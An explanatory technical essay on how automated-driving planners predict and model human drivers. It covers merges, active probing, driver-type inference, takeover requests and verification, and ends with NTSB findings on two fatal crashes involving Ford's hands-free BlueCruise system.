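A neural network trained on recorded traffic can replace these rules. Distelzweig and colleagues note that most such predictors use only past motion. Conditional predictors also take the car's own plan as an input. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes their purpose as answering the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

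Some methods use a simulator to predict how other cars would respond to one car's action. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) uses a learned driver model to control every car in a scene. To predict what would happen if one car braked, the researchers replaced that car's accelerations with five seconds of constant braking and let the others react step by step. Distelzweig and colleagues took a similar approach, adapting an existing step-by-step predictor without retraining it.

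Mustafa and colleagues object that planning with a conditional predictor brings back the leader and follower roles, and that the planner may become too aggressive because it expects others to make room. In effect, the designers have again assumed who responds to whom, but without writing an equation for it.

### Observing a merge and causing one

The data create a further problem. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 encounters, a human driver wants to merge in front of another. In 500 of them, the other driver is willing to let someone in and always yields. In the other 500, the driver is unwilling and yields only 40% of the time. Merging drivers can usually tell which is which from a nod or a slight slowing, so they merge in front of 450 of the willing drivers but only 10 of the unwilling ones. The recordings therefore contain 460 merges, and the other driver yielded in 454 of them (98.7%).

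A predictor trained on these recordings learns that drivers yield to 98.7% of merges. Suppose the planner can't see the nod and merges in front of everyone. All 500 willing drivers yield, but only 200 of the 500 unwilling ones do, so 70% yield overall. Although the predictor describes its data perfectly, the true failure rate is 30%, about 23 times the predicted 1.3%.

Write w for willingness. The predictor has estimated the first of these quantities, and the planner needs the second:

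P(yield | merge) = Σ P(yield | merge, w) × P(w | merge)

P(yield | do(merge)) = Σ P(yield | merge, w) × P(w)

The "do" means that something outside the situation, here the planner, makes the merge happen. The formulas differ only in their last factor. In recordings, a merge is evidence that the other driver was willing to yield, but a planner's decision to merge doesn't make the other driver more willing. If the predictor can see every cue that the human drivers used, the two formulas give the same prediction.

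Conditioning a prediction on the car's complete future plan is another source of false confidence. In recorded data, a merge that finished at four seconds is evidence that the other driver had made room by two seconds. On the road, a driver at two seconds can only guess what the car will do at four from what it has done so far. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) therefore argue in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that a planner should treat its plan as an intervention, and warn that ordinary conditional prediction gives overconfident estimates of the car's influence. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction for newer learned simulators, where conditioning on an action is not enough to determine how the world would respond to an action nobody took.

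The usual accuracy tests don't detect this error. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that predictions improved when the network received the car's recorded future trajectory. That improvement may come partly from real influence and partly from hindsight, and a score on recorded data can't separate the two. The simulator method avoids hindsight because each simulated car reacts only to what has already happened, but its driver model can still lack the cues for willingness.

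It is easier to measure how much a model assumes the automated car influences other drivers than to measure how much it actually does. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) trains a system to predict other cars' paths both with and without the automated car present. The difference between the two predictions is the automated car's predicted effect on the other cars. In simulation, researchers can check this by removing the automated car. On a road, the closest equivalent is to randomise whether the car merges or waits when both are safe, and compare what other drivers do.

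### Planners with no written driver model

In a planner learned end to end, any expectation about who will yield comes from the training data. If the network learned by imitating people, the problem above still applies. People tend to merge when they have reason to think someone will let them in, and the car's sensors may not detect that reason.

Some of these systems contain a world model, a component that predicts how the scene will develop, and researchers can alter or remove it to see what changes. *ForeDrive* (2026) describes one such planner. In its examples from an intersection and a turning conflict, a version without predicted futures cut across another vehicle and collided, while the full version stayed clear. The paper presents these cases only as illustrations, since the two versions also differed in other ways. Shuffling the predictions for different future times left the driving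 score unchanged, so the planner seems to use them as general context rather than as a sequence of events (the other car slows, then the gap opens). The presence of a prediction component therefore doesn't show that a planner works out how a driver will respond.

Testers can also infer the assumption from the automated car's behaviour by running the same scene many times in a simulator, changing only the gap in front of the human-driven car, and recording the smallest gap the automated car enters. They can then calculate how hard the human would have to brake. Suppose the automated car moves in 15 metres ahead of someone who is travelling 10 m/s faster. A driver who brakes immediately needs 10²/(2 × 15), or about 3.3 m/s², which is firm but manageable. A driver who takes one second to react has only 5 metres left and needs 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. If the planner regularly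 enters such gaps, it relies on drivers reacting almost instantly, even if nobody intended it to.

### Structured against black-box models

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared these approaches on a simulated three-lane road. Two trucks blocked the centre and right lanes ahead of the automated car. To score well, the car had to merge in front of a human in the left lane, who would make room. One planner used a structured model, the best-response model with learned reward weights. Another used a black-box neural network that predicted the human's plan. A third learned to drive by trial and error, with no model of the human.

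When the structured model's assumptions were exactly right, its planner merged in front of the human from the start, even though it had been pre-trained only on data from a human driving alone. The black-box planner waited for the human to pass, and more data didn't help. Even data from its own driving didn't help, because it never tried to merge and so its data never showed a human making room. It matched the structured model only when the researchers supplied data from the ideal policy, and even then it needed about ten times as much data as the structured model. The trial-and-error planner needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

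The researchers then violated the assumptions by simulating drivers who had blind spots, planned only one step ahead, panicked, or wanted to stay in front of automated cars. The structured planner still generally scored at least as well, but partly by luck. It wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a lot, so it merged sharply in front, which happened to earn more reward over the whole drive. This is hardly reassuring for safety, since the planner was rewarded for misjudging a driver who didn't want to give way. All the drivers in the study were simulated, and Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to perform better eventually, given enough of the right data.

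Lidard and colleagues blend the two kinds of model. Each driver in their game minimises

expected sum of [task cost + λ × D(π, π_ref)]

where D measures how far the driver's policy π departs from a reference policy π_ref learned from data. At λ = 0 this is an ordinary game, and as λ grows it becomes imitation. In 100 simulated approaches to a pair of toll booths, an ordinary Nash solver never got the two cars into separate lanes, although it never crashed. The blend succeeded every time, also without crashing, with only a simple turning rule as its reference.

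In a harder racing test, the reference policy, learned from two expert human racers, always overtook its rival but stayed safe in only 73% of 100 simulated races. Blending raised that to 85%, and adding a second, more cautious reference behaviour raised it to 95%, with overtaking in 92%. The outcome depended heavily on the weight λ. In one demonstration with the single aggressive reference, raising λ from 50 to 50,000 turned a safe pass into a crash. These results support blending, but a planner that fails in 5% of simulated races is far from ready for public roads.

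### What speaks for each choice

Assuming a fixed leader is easiest to defend when the car has visibly moved first and the other driver has time to react. Nash models with errors have the best support from real traffic, provided the planner looks for more than one equilibrium. Level-k models need little enough computation to handle scenes with many cars, and they can represent drivers who don't think about others at all. Inferring roles makes sense in encounters long enough to provide evidence, such as a slow approach to a junction. The hierarchical game suits two-car motorway manoeuvres that take several seconds, and social value orientation helps where drivers vary widely in courtesy.

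Learned predictors can handle crowded scenes and driving habits that no designer specified. They are most trustworthy where the data include merges made whether or not the other driver was willing to yield. Structured models need much less data and are easier to inspect, so they are probably the better starting point for rare manoeuvres. Blending the two lets a designer rely more on imitation as data accumulate.

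Whichever model the designer picks, the planner can also make a wrong guess less harmful. If the car starts its merge early and slowly enough to back out when the driver holds speed, a wrong guess causes a few seconds of delay instead of the outcome scored −100 in the table.

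## Estimating an individual driver on the road

When a car starts a merge slowly enough to abandon it, the affected driver's response also provides evidence about that driver. The driver may brake, speed up or carry on unchanged, and each response is more typical of some drivers than of others. Sadigh used this evidence to relax the stability assumption. Her extended planner treats the reward weights as a hidden quantity, θ, that varies between drivers, and estimates θ during the encounter.

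### Updating the belief

The planner keeps a short list of driver types, each with its own θ, and a probability b(θ) for each type. After every time step it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

b_new(θ) ∝ b_old(θ) × P(h | x, a, θ)

The last factor is the probability that a driver of type θ would choose the observed action h, given the state x and the car's action a. Sadigh computes it from the approximately rational model, which makes it proportional to exp(R_H), where R_H uses the weights for type θ.

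Suppose attentive and distracted drivers are equally common. After a small nudge toward their lane, attentive drivers brake with probability 0.9 and distracted drivers with probability 0.2. If the driver brakes,

P(attentive | brakes) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

If the driver doesn't brake,

P(distracted | doesn't brake) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

These are probabilities that the driver is of a given type, but a merge depends on the probability that the driver yields. A driver who braked for one nudge will brake for a second with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 77%. Seven such responses in a row would raise the estimated probability that the driver is attentive above 99.99%, but attentive drivers in this example still fail to brake 1 time in 10. The earlier case allowed fewer than 1 failure in 10,000. A full merge also requires more of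 the driver than a nudge does. The estimate is therefore a better reason to abandon a merge than to complete one.

### Acting in order to learn

A planner that only observes a driver learns little about preferences the driver has no chance to show. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes a simulation of a driver who wanted to travel at 25 m/s but was following an automated car travelling at 20 m/s. After 50 seconds, a passive planner estimated the driver's desired speed at 19.86 m/s, while a planner that alternated five seconds of observation with five seconds of actions chosen to test its estimate put it at 23.56 m/s.

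Sadigh's planner looks for such evidence because she added a term to the car's reward:

r = λ × [H(b_old) − H(b_new)] + r_A

The entropy of the belief, H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log b(θ), is largest when all types are equally likely and zero when the planner is certain. The weight λ sets how much ordinary reward r_A the car will give up for information. Since the planner can't know in advance how the driver will respond, it maximises the expected total under its current belief.

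In the example, the entropy before the nudge is 1 bit. It falls to 0.68 bits if the driver brakes, which happens 55% of the time, and to 0.50 bits otherwise. The average is 0.60 bits, so the nudge's expected information gain is 0.40 bits. If the car stays in its lane and both types of driver hold their speed, the expected gain is zero. If λ is large enough, the optimisation selects the nudge.

Sadigh tested three situations, in which the car nudged into the human's lane on a highway, braked slightly in front of the human, or inched forward at a junction. With simulated drivers who followed the model exactly, the active planner identified the driver's state more accurately than the passive planner in every situation. The passive planner sometimes classified distracted drivers as attentive, and vice versa.

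Sadigh and colleagues then recruited eight licensed drivers, aged 21 to 26, for the same simple simulator. The participants drove attentively in some runs and played a phone game in others. The active and passive planners together assigned "attentive" an average probability of 0.66 when drivers were attentive and 0.34 when they were distracted (F = 3080.3, p < 0.0001). The active planner separated the two conditions more clearly than the passive one (interaction F = 1444.8). Sadigh and colleagues also report that active estimation made the car more efficient. These results support the method, but they come from only eight people. The averages include early moments with little evidence, but 0.34 is still an uncomfortably high probability of "attentive" for someone playing a phone game.

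The distracted type is also questionable. Sadigh created it by lowering the weight on avoiding collisions in the learned driver model. The modelled driver therefore still sees the car and foresees its plan, but cares less about hitting it, whereas a real driver looking at a phone cares as much as anyone but reacts late. The difference matters if the driver looks up halfway through the nudge and brakes hard or swerves, which the model is unlikely to predict.

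### What a nudge does to someone who isn't looking

A probe works because different types of driver respond to it differently. In the highway scene, the sign of distraction is that the driver does nothing as the cars get closer. In Sadigh's user study, the car moved back into its lane, braked less or backed away from the junction when the driver was distracted. These were the right responses, but the car had to approach the driver first. How close it went depended partly on λ, which Sadigh chose by experiment. Wang and colleagues also chose the weight on their safety term by trial.

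A car nudging toward a distracted driver from the side may also be where that driver looks least. In *CoCAtt* (2021), a driver-attention dataset with gaze recordings, distracted drivers looked more at the centre of the scene and less toward the rear mirror. Distraction had a stronger effect when an autopilot was driving.

A designer can limit the hazard by allowing only probes that stay safe if the driver never responds. For a sideways nudge, the remaining gap is at least

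g − n − d × T

where g is the sideways gap before the nudge, n is the size of the nudge, d is the fastest drift the designer allows for in the other car, and T is the time the automated car needs to observe the response and return. Two cars centred in ordinary lanes might be 1.8 metres apart. With a drift of 0.3 m/s and T = 2.5 seconds, a 0.6-metre nudge leaves at least 0.45 metres. A one-metre nudge leaves 5 centimetres, so the planner should reject it however informative it might be.

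Braking gently can let an automated car probe how the driver behind responds without using much of the gap between them. If the car slows by 1 m/s over one second, holds that speed for a second and takes another second to recover, a follower who doesn't respond comes only 2 metres closer. This calculation doesn't cover a driver who overreacts, so the planner should also check what is beside and behind that driver. If the car would wait however the driver responded, it has no reason to probe.

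### What driver types gain without probing

Sadigh's information term is a shortcut for solving the full problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state, here the driver's type, is hidden. A POMDP planner accounts for how each future observation will change its belief and improve its later choices. The value of information is then exactly the improvement in those choices, and the designer doesn't need to pick λ. Exact solutions are impractical for problems of this size, so planners search a sample of possible futures.

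*Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the clearest measurement of the gain. In its simulations, a car had 1,000 metres to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway. The other drivers ranged from timid (a desired speed of 27.8 m/s and a two-second gap) to aggressive (38.9 m/s and a one-second gap). A planner that assumed every driver was average often reached the left lane but caused many unsafe situations. A planner that treated the differences between drivers as random noise was safer but never succeeded more than 80% of the time. Compared with both, the POMDP planner typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%.

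A planner using a simple running estimate of aggressiveness did nearly as well as one given each driver's true parameters when all the traits went together, so that anyone who drove fast also followed closely and was less polite. The full POMDP planner had a clear advantage over the simple estimate when the traits were independent.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer simulated 5,000 runs for each setting, so chance is unlikely to explain their results. Their simulated drivers never crash, so the study can't give a collision rate. "Unsafe" means that some vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or fell below 15 m/s. The simulated drivers also come from models of traffic flow, which may not represent individual people accurately.

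The researchers then made the drivers more varied than the planner's model allowed, and performance fell substantially. It fell only slightly when the drivers were less varied than the model allowed. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a model that allows for a wider range of drivers than the planner is likely to meet.

### Drivers missing from the list

A wider range doesn't help when the planner's model leaves out the driver's type. Suppose the driver in the nudge example is attentive but refuses to yield. When the driver doesn't brake after one nudge, a planner that models only attentive and distracted drivers assigns a probability of 0.89 to "distracted". If the driver still hasn't braked after three nudges, the probability rises to 0.998. Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the types in the model, so nearly all of it goes to a wrong type.

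Mistaking a determined driver for a distracted one may do no harm at first, because the car should not merge close in front of either. But the planner also uses the driver's estimated type to predict what the driver will do next. If it predicts that a distracted driver will hold speed, it may pull ahead and merge into what looks like a large gap. A driver who is determined not to let the car in may accelerate and close the gap.

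Adding a third type helps only if the planner observes something that distinguishes it. For example, suppose 45% of drivers are attentive and willing, 45% are distracted, and 10% refuse and brake only 5% of the time. A failure to brake raises the probability of refusal only from 10% to 19%, because distracted drivers often fail to brake too. Acceleration is more informative. If 60% of refusing drivers speed up, compared with 5% of distracted drivers and 2% of willing ones, a driver who speeds up has a 66% chance of being a refuser. The two-type planner would instead assign a 71% probability to distraction.

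### Widening the prediction when the model stops fitting

No list will include everyone, so a planner also needs some measure of how well its model is working. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use the rationality coefficient β for this. They read a low β as a sign that the model describes the person badly, whether or not the person is behaving rationally. Their planner keeps probabilities for about ten values of β and updates them after each observed action:

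b_new(β) ∝ b_old(β) × P(h | x, β, θ)

When a person behaves as predicted, higher values of β become more probable and the prediction narrows. When the person does something the model gave a low probability, lower values become more probable, the prediction spreads over more of the available actions, and the planner leaves more room. The planner can estimate β and θ together, and Fisac and colleagues suggest distracted, cautious and aggressive drivers as possible types.

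They tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated quadcopter flying nearby. When people walked straight to a known goal, the adaptive planner did about as well as planners that kept β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive planner almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than both fixed planners, which came closer to the people. When people headed for an unknown goal, all three planners kept similar distances, but the adaptive planner was several seconds faster.

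This is good evidence for the idea in a room with slow-moving people, but driving is harder. The method assumes that the person doesn't react to the robot, so a version for merging would also need to model how the driver reacts to the car. The planner also accepted a predicted collision probability of up to 1%, which is far too high for a car that merges many times a day. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this work with faster computation, again for robot navigation.

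The update can work quickly. Suppose yielding is worth 1 unit more to a driver than holding speed, and the planner assigns 95% probability to β = 5 and 5% to β = 0. The planner then predicts that the driver will yield with probability 0.97. If the driver clearly holds speed instead, the probability of β = 0 rises to 80%, and the predicted probability of yielding at the next choice falls to 0.60, which is low enough to make the planner back off.

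Whether the surprise comes in time is another matter. Before the merge, the driver is cruising along as the model predicts, so confidence is high when the car starts to move over. An attentive driver may take a second to react, and during that second the planner can't distinguish a driver who is about to brake from one who never will. The car can escape only if

time to contact > reaction time + detection time + withdrawal time

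The car needs 2.9 seconds: one second to react, 0.4 seconds (two planning steps) to detect the problem and 1.5 seconds to withdraw. A human driver 15 metres behind and closing at 10 m/s would reach it in 1.5 seconds. At that closing speed, the gap would have to be at least 29 metres.

Some wrong driver models still fit the observed behaviour. The refusing driver who merely holds speed looks just like a distracted one, so the planner's confidence in the wrong type stays high. β falls only when no type on the list explains the behaviour, as when the driver accelerates hard. Even β = 0 describes a driver who picks actions at random, and a driver determined to close the gap is more dangerous. To stay safe with such a driver, the planner needs a fallback based on reachable sets, which cover everything the other car could physically do within stated limits.

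Old evidence can also delay the planner in detecting that a driver has changed. Suppose a driver brakes for three nudges and then picks up a phone. The two-type planner puts the probability that the driver is attentive at 98.9% after the three nudges, and still at 92% after one missed response. Fisac and colleagues reduce the weight of old evidence by moving the probabilities slightly back toward equal between observations. If the planner in the example moves them 10% of the way before each update, the probability after the missed response is 62%. The drawback is that the planner can never reach quite as high a probability for a driver who really is consistent.

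### Drivers who learn about the car

People also change because of what the car does. Anyone who meets enough cautious cars has a reason to stop yielding to them.

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, put people through 36 encounters, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, with a car that used the same leader–follower calculation as Sadigh's planner. The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose a response from a menu. By the end they passed the car significantly more often than at the start (Z = −5.798, p < 0.001), except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at first. Ten people in a driving simulator also got further along the road by the last encounter, in all three settings. They had already practised to expert level without automated cars, so general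 improvement at driving probably doesn't explain the change.

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test over a longer period, with 20 people each driving 180 encounters, 60 with each of three planners. The leader–follower planner influenced people at first, but they learned to avoid or work around its manoeuvres. Adding random noise to its actions didn't prevent this. A planner that modelled how its behaviour would change the driver's future strategy kept influencing people through 30 repetitions in each setting.

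Participants also found that planner harder to predict, so its influence on them had a drawback. In the 2022 work, one proposed remedy was for the car to keep people unsure whether it would try to avoid collisions. That may win the right of way in a simulator, but other drivers rely on being able to predict a car, and a driver who misjudges what it will do may not get out of its way.

The evidence that people learn to anticipate a planner within about a dozen encounters is fairly strong for simulators, since results were similar across two driving studies and two ways of responding. It is much weaker for predicting what drivers will do on real roads. The samples were small, the in-person drivers were mostly young, the encounters followed one another immediately, and participants lost only points if they crashed. The researchers also rewarded the car for slowing people down while participants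 earned points for making progress, which probably made resistance more likely than in an ordinary merge.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, studied people who bullied a virtual automated car when the two had to negotiate. The researchers gave the car a policy that left bullies worse off while disadvantaging the car as little as possible, and this discouraged bullying. On a public road, though, punishing a driver could itself be dangerous.

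Pedestrians have a similar incentive if they know that a car will always stop. The closest evidence is an experiment by Sagheb and colleagues with a drone and 11 people on foot. As participants got used to a drone that always yielded at the same distance, they seemed to insist on going first more often. But the evidence is weak, because the increase in the time the drone spent backing away was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

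A driver may never meet the same automated car twice, but every car in a fleet can run the same planner, so what drivers learn from one car will carry over to the next. An estimate that starts afresh with each encounter would miss the resulting change in drivers' behavior. The operator would have to keep measuring how often drivers yield after the cars are in service, and update the planner's starting probabilities as that rate changes.

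## Modelling the driver in the car's own seat

A semi-autonomous car can observe and alert its own driver more easily than it can other drivers, but it also depends on its own driver more. The planner can often still brake if another driver doesn't yield, but the car loses its backup if its own driver doesn't respond.

Designers of these cars assume that the driver watches the road, understands what the system can't do, notices a request to take over and takes control in time. At Level 2 the request may never come, because the system may not detect that it has missed a hazard. At Level 3 the driver is allowed to look away, so safety depends on the request and the driver's response. Even small failure rates add up. If each assumption holds 99% of the time when the earlier ones have held, the driver fails as a backup in about 1 emergency in 25.

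Some controllers override the driver when the driver seems about to make a mistake. Others call on the driver when the controller can no longer guarantee safety.

### Overriding the driver's steering

Vasudevan and colleagues (2012) and Shia and colleagues (2014) designed controllers that leave the steering to the driver most of the time. These controllers use the driver's observed posture and past behaviour to predict where the car will go over the next few seconds, and intervene only if the predicted path is unsafe.

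Suppose a car is 0.9 metres from the edge of its lane and drifting toward it at 0.3 m/s, so it will cross the line in three seconds. Past recordings show that this driver corrects within two seconds when their eyes are up and both hands are on the wheel. The car would drift 0.6 metres at most, so the controller does nothing. When the same driver is reaching for a phone, corrections have taken up to four seconds. The predicted drift is 1.2 metres, enough to cross the line, so the controller steers. A lane-keeping system without a driver model would have to treat both cases alike, either annoying the attentive driver or reacting late for the distracted one.

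The recordings limit how accurate the prediction can be. If a driver has never had to swerve with one hand on a phone, the recordings don't show how that driver would do it. In *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014) make the more basic objection that letting a controller override the driver is unsafe, especially since the car's surroundings are hard to model fully. If the driver is crossing the line to avoid a loose tyre that the sensors have missed, the controller will steer the car back toward the tyre.

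### Warning the driver before the guarantee lapses

Li and colleagues therefore let the driver override the controller, and designed the controller to ask for help early enough. They started from the 2013 description of Level 3 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which expected the driver to be available for occasional control "with sufficiently comfortable transition time". They turned this into four requirements:

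- Monitoring: the controller decides whether to warn from what has already happened, including the other cars' latest move, and not from predictions.
- Minimal intervention: its warnings minimise a cost that combines the chance that the other cars would go on to force a failure with the burden of having the person drive.
- Prescience: it warns at least T steps before any unsafe state.
- Conditional correctness: it drives correctly until it warns, and for T − 1 steps afterwards.

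T stands for the driver's response time, counted in the controller's time steps. If a step lasts half a second and the driver needs 2.5 seconds, T is 5. Let F(q) be true when a state q is unsafe, let *auto* be true while the controller is willing to drive, and let R(q) be the set of states reachable from q within T − 1 steps. Conditional correctness then means:

if *auto* is true at q, F(q) is false

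if *auto* switches to false at q, F(q′) is false for every q′ in R(q)

The designer of such a controller writes the rules of the road and the car's goals in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or eventually happen. Software then treats driving as a game between the car and everything outside it. If the car can win whatever the others do, the software produces a fully automated controller that never needs the driver. Otherwise it computes a counterstrategy, a set of moves by the other cars that forces the automated car to break a rule.

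The counterstrategy forms a graph in which each arrow is a possible next move. The algorithm removes every state within T − 1 steps of failure, since a warning there would come too late. It then looks for the set of arrows with the lowest total weight that can be cut so that no route leads from the start to failure. The controller warns the driver if the other cars make a move that matches one of the cut arrows.

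An arrow straight into failure costs 1. An earlier arrow costs

penalty × (steps to failure) / (number of moves open to the other cars)

With a penalty of 1, two steps to failure and four possible moves, the arrow for an early move has a weight of 0.5. If a single early move leads to the danger, the algorithm cuts there and warns early. If three early moves all lead to one final move, cutting them has a total weight of 1.5, so the algorithm waits for the final move, provided T allows it. Sadigh notes that cuts nearer the start are more conservative. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that this design is practical because the controller raises no alarm as long as the other cars aren't following the counterstrategy.

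Li and colleagues studied a case in which car A must follow car B while car C drives nearby. They divided a two-lane road into squares. Car A can see two squares ahead unless something blocks its view. A and C can move up to two squares per step, and B can move one. A must keep B in view and must not hit anything. No controller can guarantee both, because C can move into a position that blocks A's view and path.

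They set T = 1. With A on square 4, B on 6 and C on 1, the algorithm found three moves that should trigger a warning. One of them, written with G for "always" and X for "at the next step", is

G((A on 4 and B on 6 and C on 1) → not X(B on 8 and C on 5))

In the other two, B stays on 6 while C moves to either 3 or 5. If none of the three happens, the controller meets all its requirements without help. If one does, the driver gets a warning at least one step before a possible failure.

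One step may not be enough warning. Sadigh gives human reaction times at the wheel as 1 to 2.5 seconds, depending on the task and the driver, so with half-second steps the slower drivers would need T = 5. The method's theorem applies only if every failure is at least T steps from the start, but car C can cause a failure within two steps, so for this starting position no warning could come early enough for a slow driver.

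The requirements also don't guarantee that the driver can prevent the failure. A driver who takes over has the same brakes and the same road as the controller. The driver can help by seeing something the sensors miss or by giving up a goal, such as following car B, and the other cars may not behave as badly as the worst case assumes. In the example the failure is losing sight of a car, which does no harm. If the failure were a collision, the designer would also have to show that a safe action remains by the time the driver takes control.

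Newer work combines warning and overriding. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) synthesises a controller with nominal, advisory and intervention modes. In one example, it sends the driver a hint when the car ahead is 15 distance units away and brakes when the gap shrinks to 12, so it no longer relies on the driver to respond to the hint. Its guarantee covers all driver behaviour that its learned model allows, but a driver who acts outside the model can still invalidate the guarantee.

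### Computing the chance that the driver responds

A fixed T implies that every driver will respond by the deadline, whereas a probabilistic driver model gives the chance that they will. In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (2014), Sadigh and colleagues built such a model from data and analysed it by probabilistic model checking, in which software calculates the probability that a model satisfies a precisely stated property.

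Suppose a car asks a driver who is looking away to take over. In each second, a driver who is looking away looks up with probability 0.6, and a driver who has already looked up takes control with probability 0.5. Let e(n) be the probability that the driver is still looking away after n seconds, and l(n) the probability that the driver has looked up but not taken control. Then

e(n+1) = 0.4 × e(n)

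l(n+1) = 0.6 × e(n) + 0.5 × l(n)

Starting from e(0) = 1 and l(0) = 0, the probability that the driver has not taken control after ten seconds is e(10) + l(10), or 0.5%. A model checker does this calculation for models with far too many states to work through by hand. It covers every sequence of events in the model, whereas a simulation only samples them.

The recordings won't determine the two probabilities exactly, so a careful modeller gives each a range. If the probability of looking up is between 0.5 and 0.7, and that of taking control is between 0.4 and 0.6, the failure rate lies between 0.07% and 2.6%. Modest uncertainty in the inputs produces this wide range, and a regulator who sees only the figure of 0.5% would not know about it.

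Even the range holds only if the model has the right structure. This model assumes that all drivers are alike and that someone who has been looking away for nine seconds is as likely to look up as someone who has just looked away. If 1 driver in 20 is so drowsy that the chance of looking up is only 5% per second, the failure rate rises to 3.8%, which is outside the range even though the range was calculated correctly. The result describes the model, and it applies to real drivers only to the extent that someone has compared the model with people in the same condition.

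Engineers can also use such models to design the controller. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems*, did this for a surveillance drone with an imperfect remote operator. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) describes how to synthesise a controller that keeps a car's driver attentive, using design variables that include alerts and speed levels. The paper leaves a driving-simulator test and controllers that tolerate variation between drivers to future work, and a design like this needs both before anyone can rely on its probabilities.

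### Designing for the slowest drivers

The reaction times that Sadigh quotes are for people who are driving. Someone who has let the car drive must also look up, work out what is happening and get hands and feet into position. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed research on how long this takes and how much time the cars allow. They found that drivers vary too much for any fixed time budget to suit them all, and they favour budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation. If a budget is too short, the takeover is unsafe or uncomfortable, and if it is too long, drivers become less alert.

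A design built around the average driver does badly here. In the invented distribution below (lognormal, with a log standard deviation of 0.6), half of drivers take over within 4 seconds, but a long tail of slow responses raises the mean to 4.8 seconds.

| Time budget | Distance covered at 30 m/s | Drivers who take over too late |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 seconds (the mean) | 144 m | 38% |
| 10 seconds | 300 m | 6.3% |
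| 16.2 seconds | 486 m | 1% |
| 25.5 seconds | 765 m | 0.1% |

Adding a margin to the mean helps less than it seems. About 1 driver in 60 would need more than 14.5 seconds, but a designer who measured the same mean and standard deviation and assumed a bell curve would expect only 1 in 1,000 to need that long.

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 automated lane-keeping systems, generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over, and the car keeps driving during that time. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, usually slowing to a stop. In the example, 6.3% of requests would end this way. Stopping in a live lane has its own dangers, but safety no longer depends entirely on the driver responding.

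A longer warning also requires the car to recognise trouble from further away. With half-second steps, a 16.2-second warning means T = 33 and a distance of nearly half a kilometre. The car would also warn about many situations that resolve themselves, so drivers may learn to ignore it.

More time may not help drivers who have stopped paying attention. In an earlier NHTSA investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, drivers who hit emergency vehicles in the crashes with video should have been able to see them for an average of eight seconds before impact (Fortune, 2022). Many of the drivers in the investigation had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but took no action. Slow reflexes are an unlikely explanation, because eight seconds is several times an ordinary reaction time.

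### What investigators found in supervised cars

Carmakers have since added cameras that track the driver's eyes. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), shows how such a camera can fail. It examines two 2024 crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode.

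In San Antonio, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a stationary Honda on a motorway and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked or steered. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

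BlueCruise defined distraction as looking away from the road for more than five seconds without a break, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the clock. Under that rule, a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2 would never get an alert, despite spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, the car would travel about 164 metres during each look away. The system alerted the driver in that crash 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact, but a glance long enough to reset the timer was not enough for him to recognise a stopped car.

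In Philadelphia, a Ford Mach-E doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit two stationary cars and killed both drivers. The NTSB found that the Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. The camera in Ford's BlueCruise system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and Ford had not designed the system to detect impairment.

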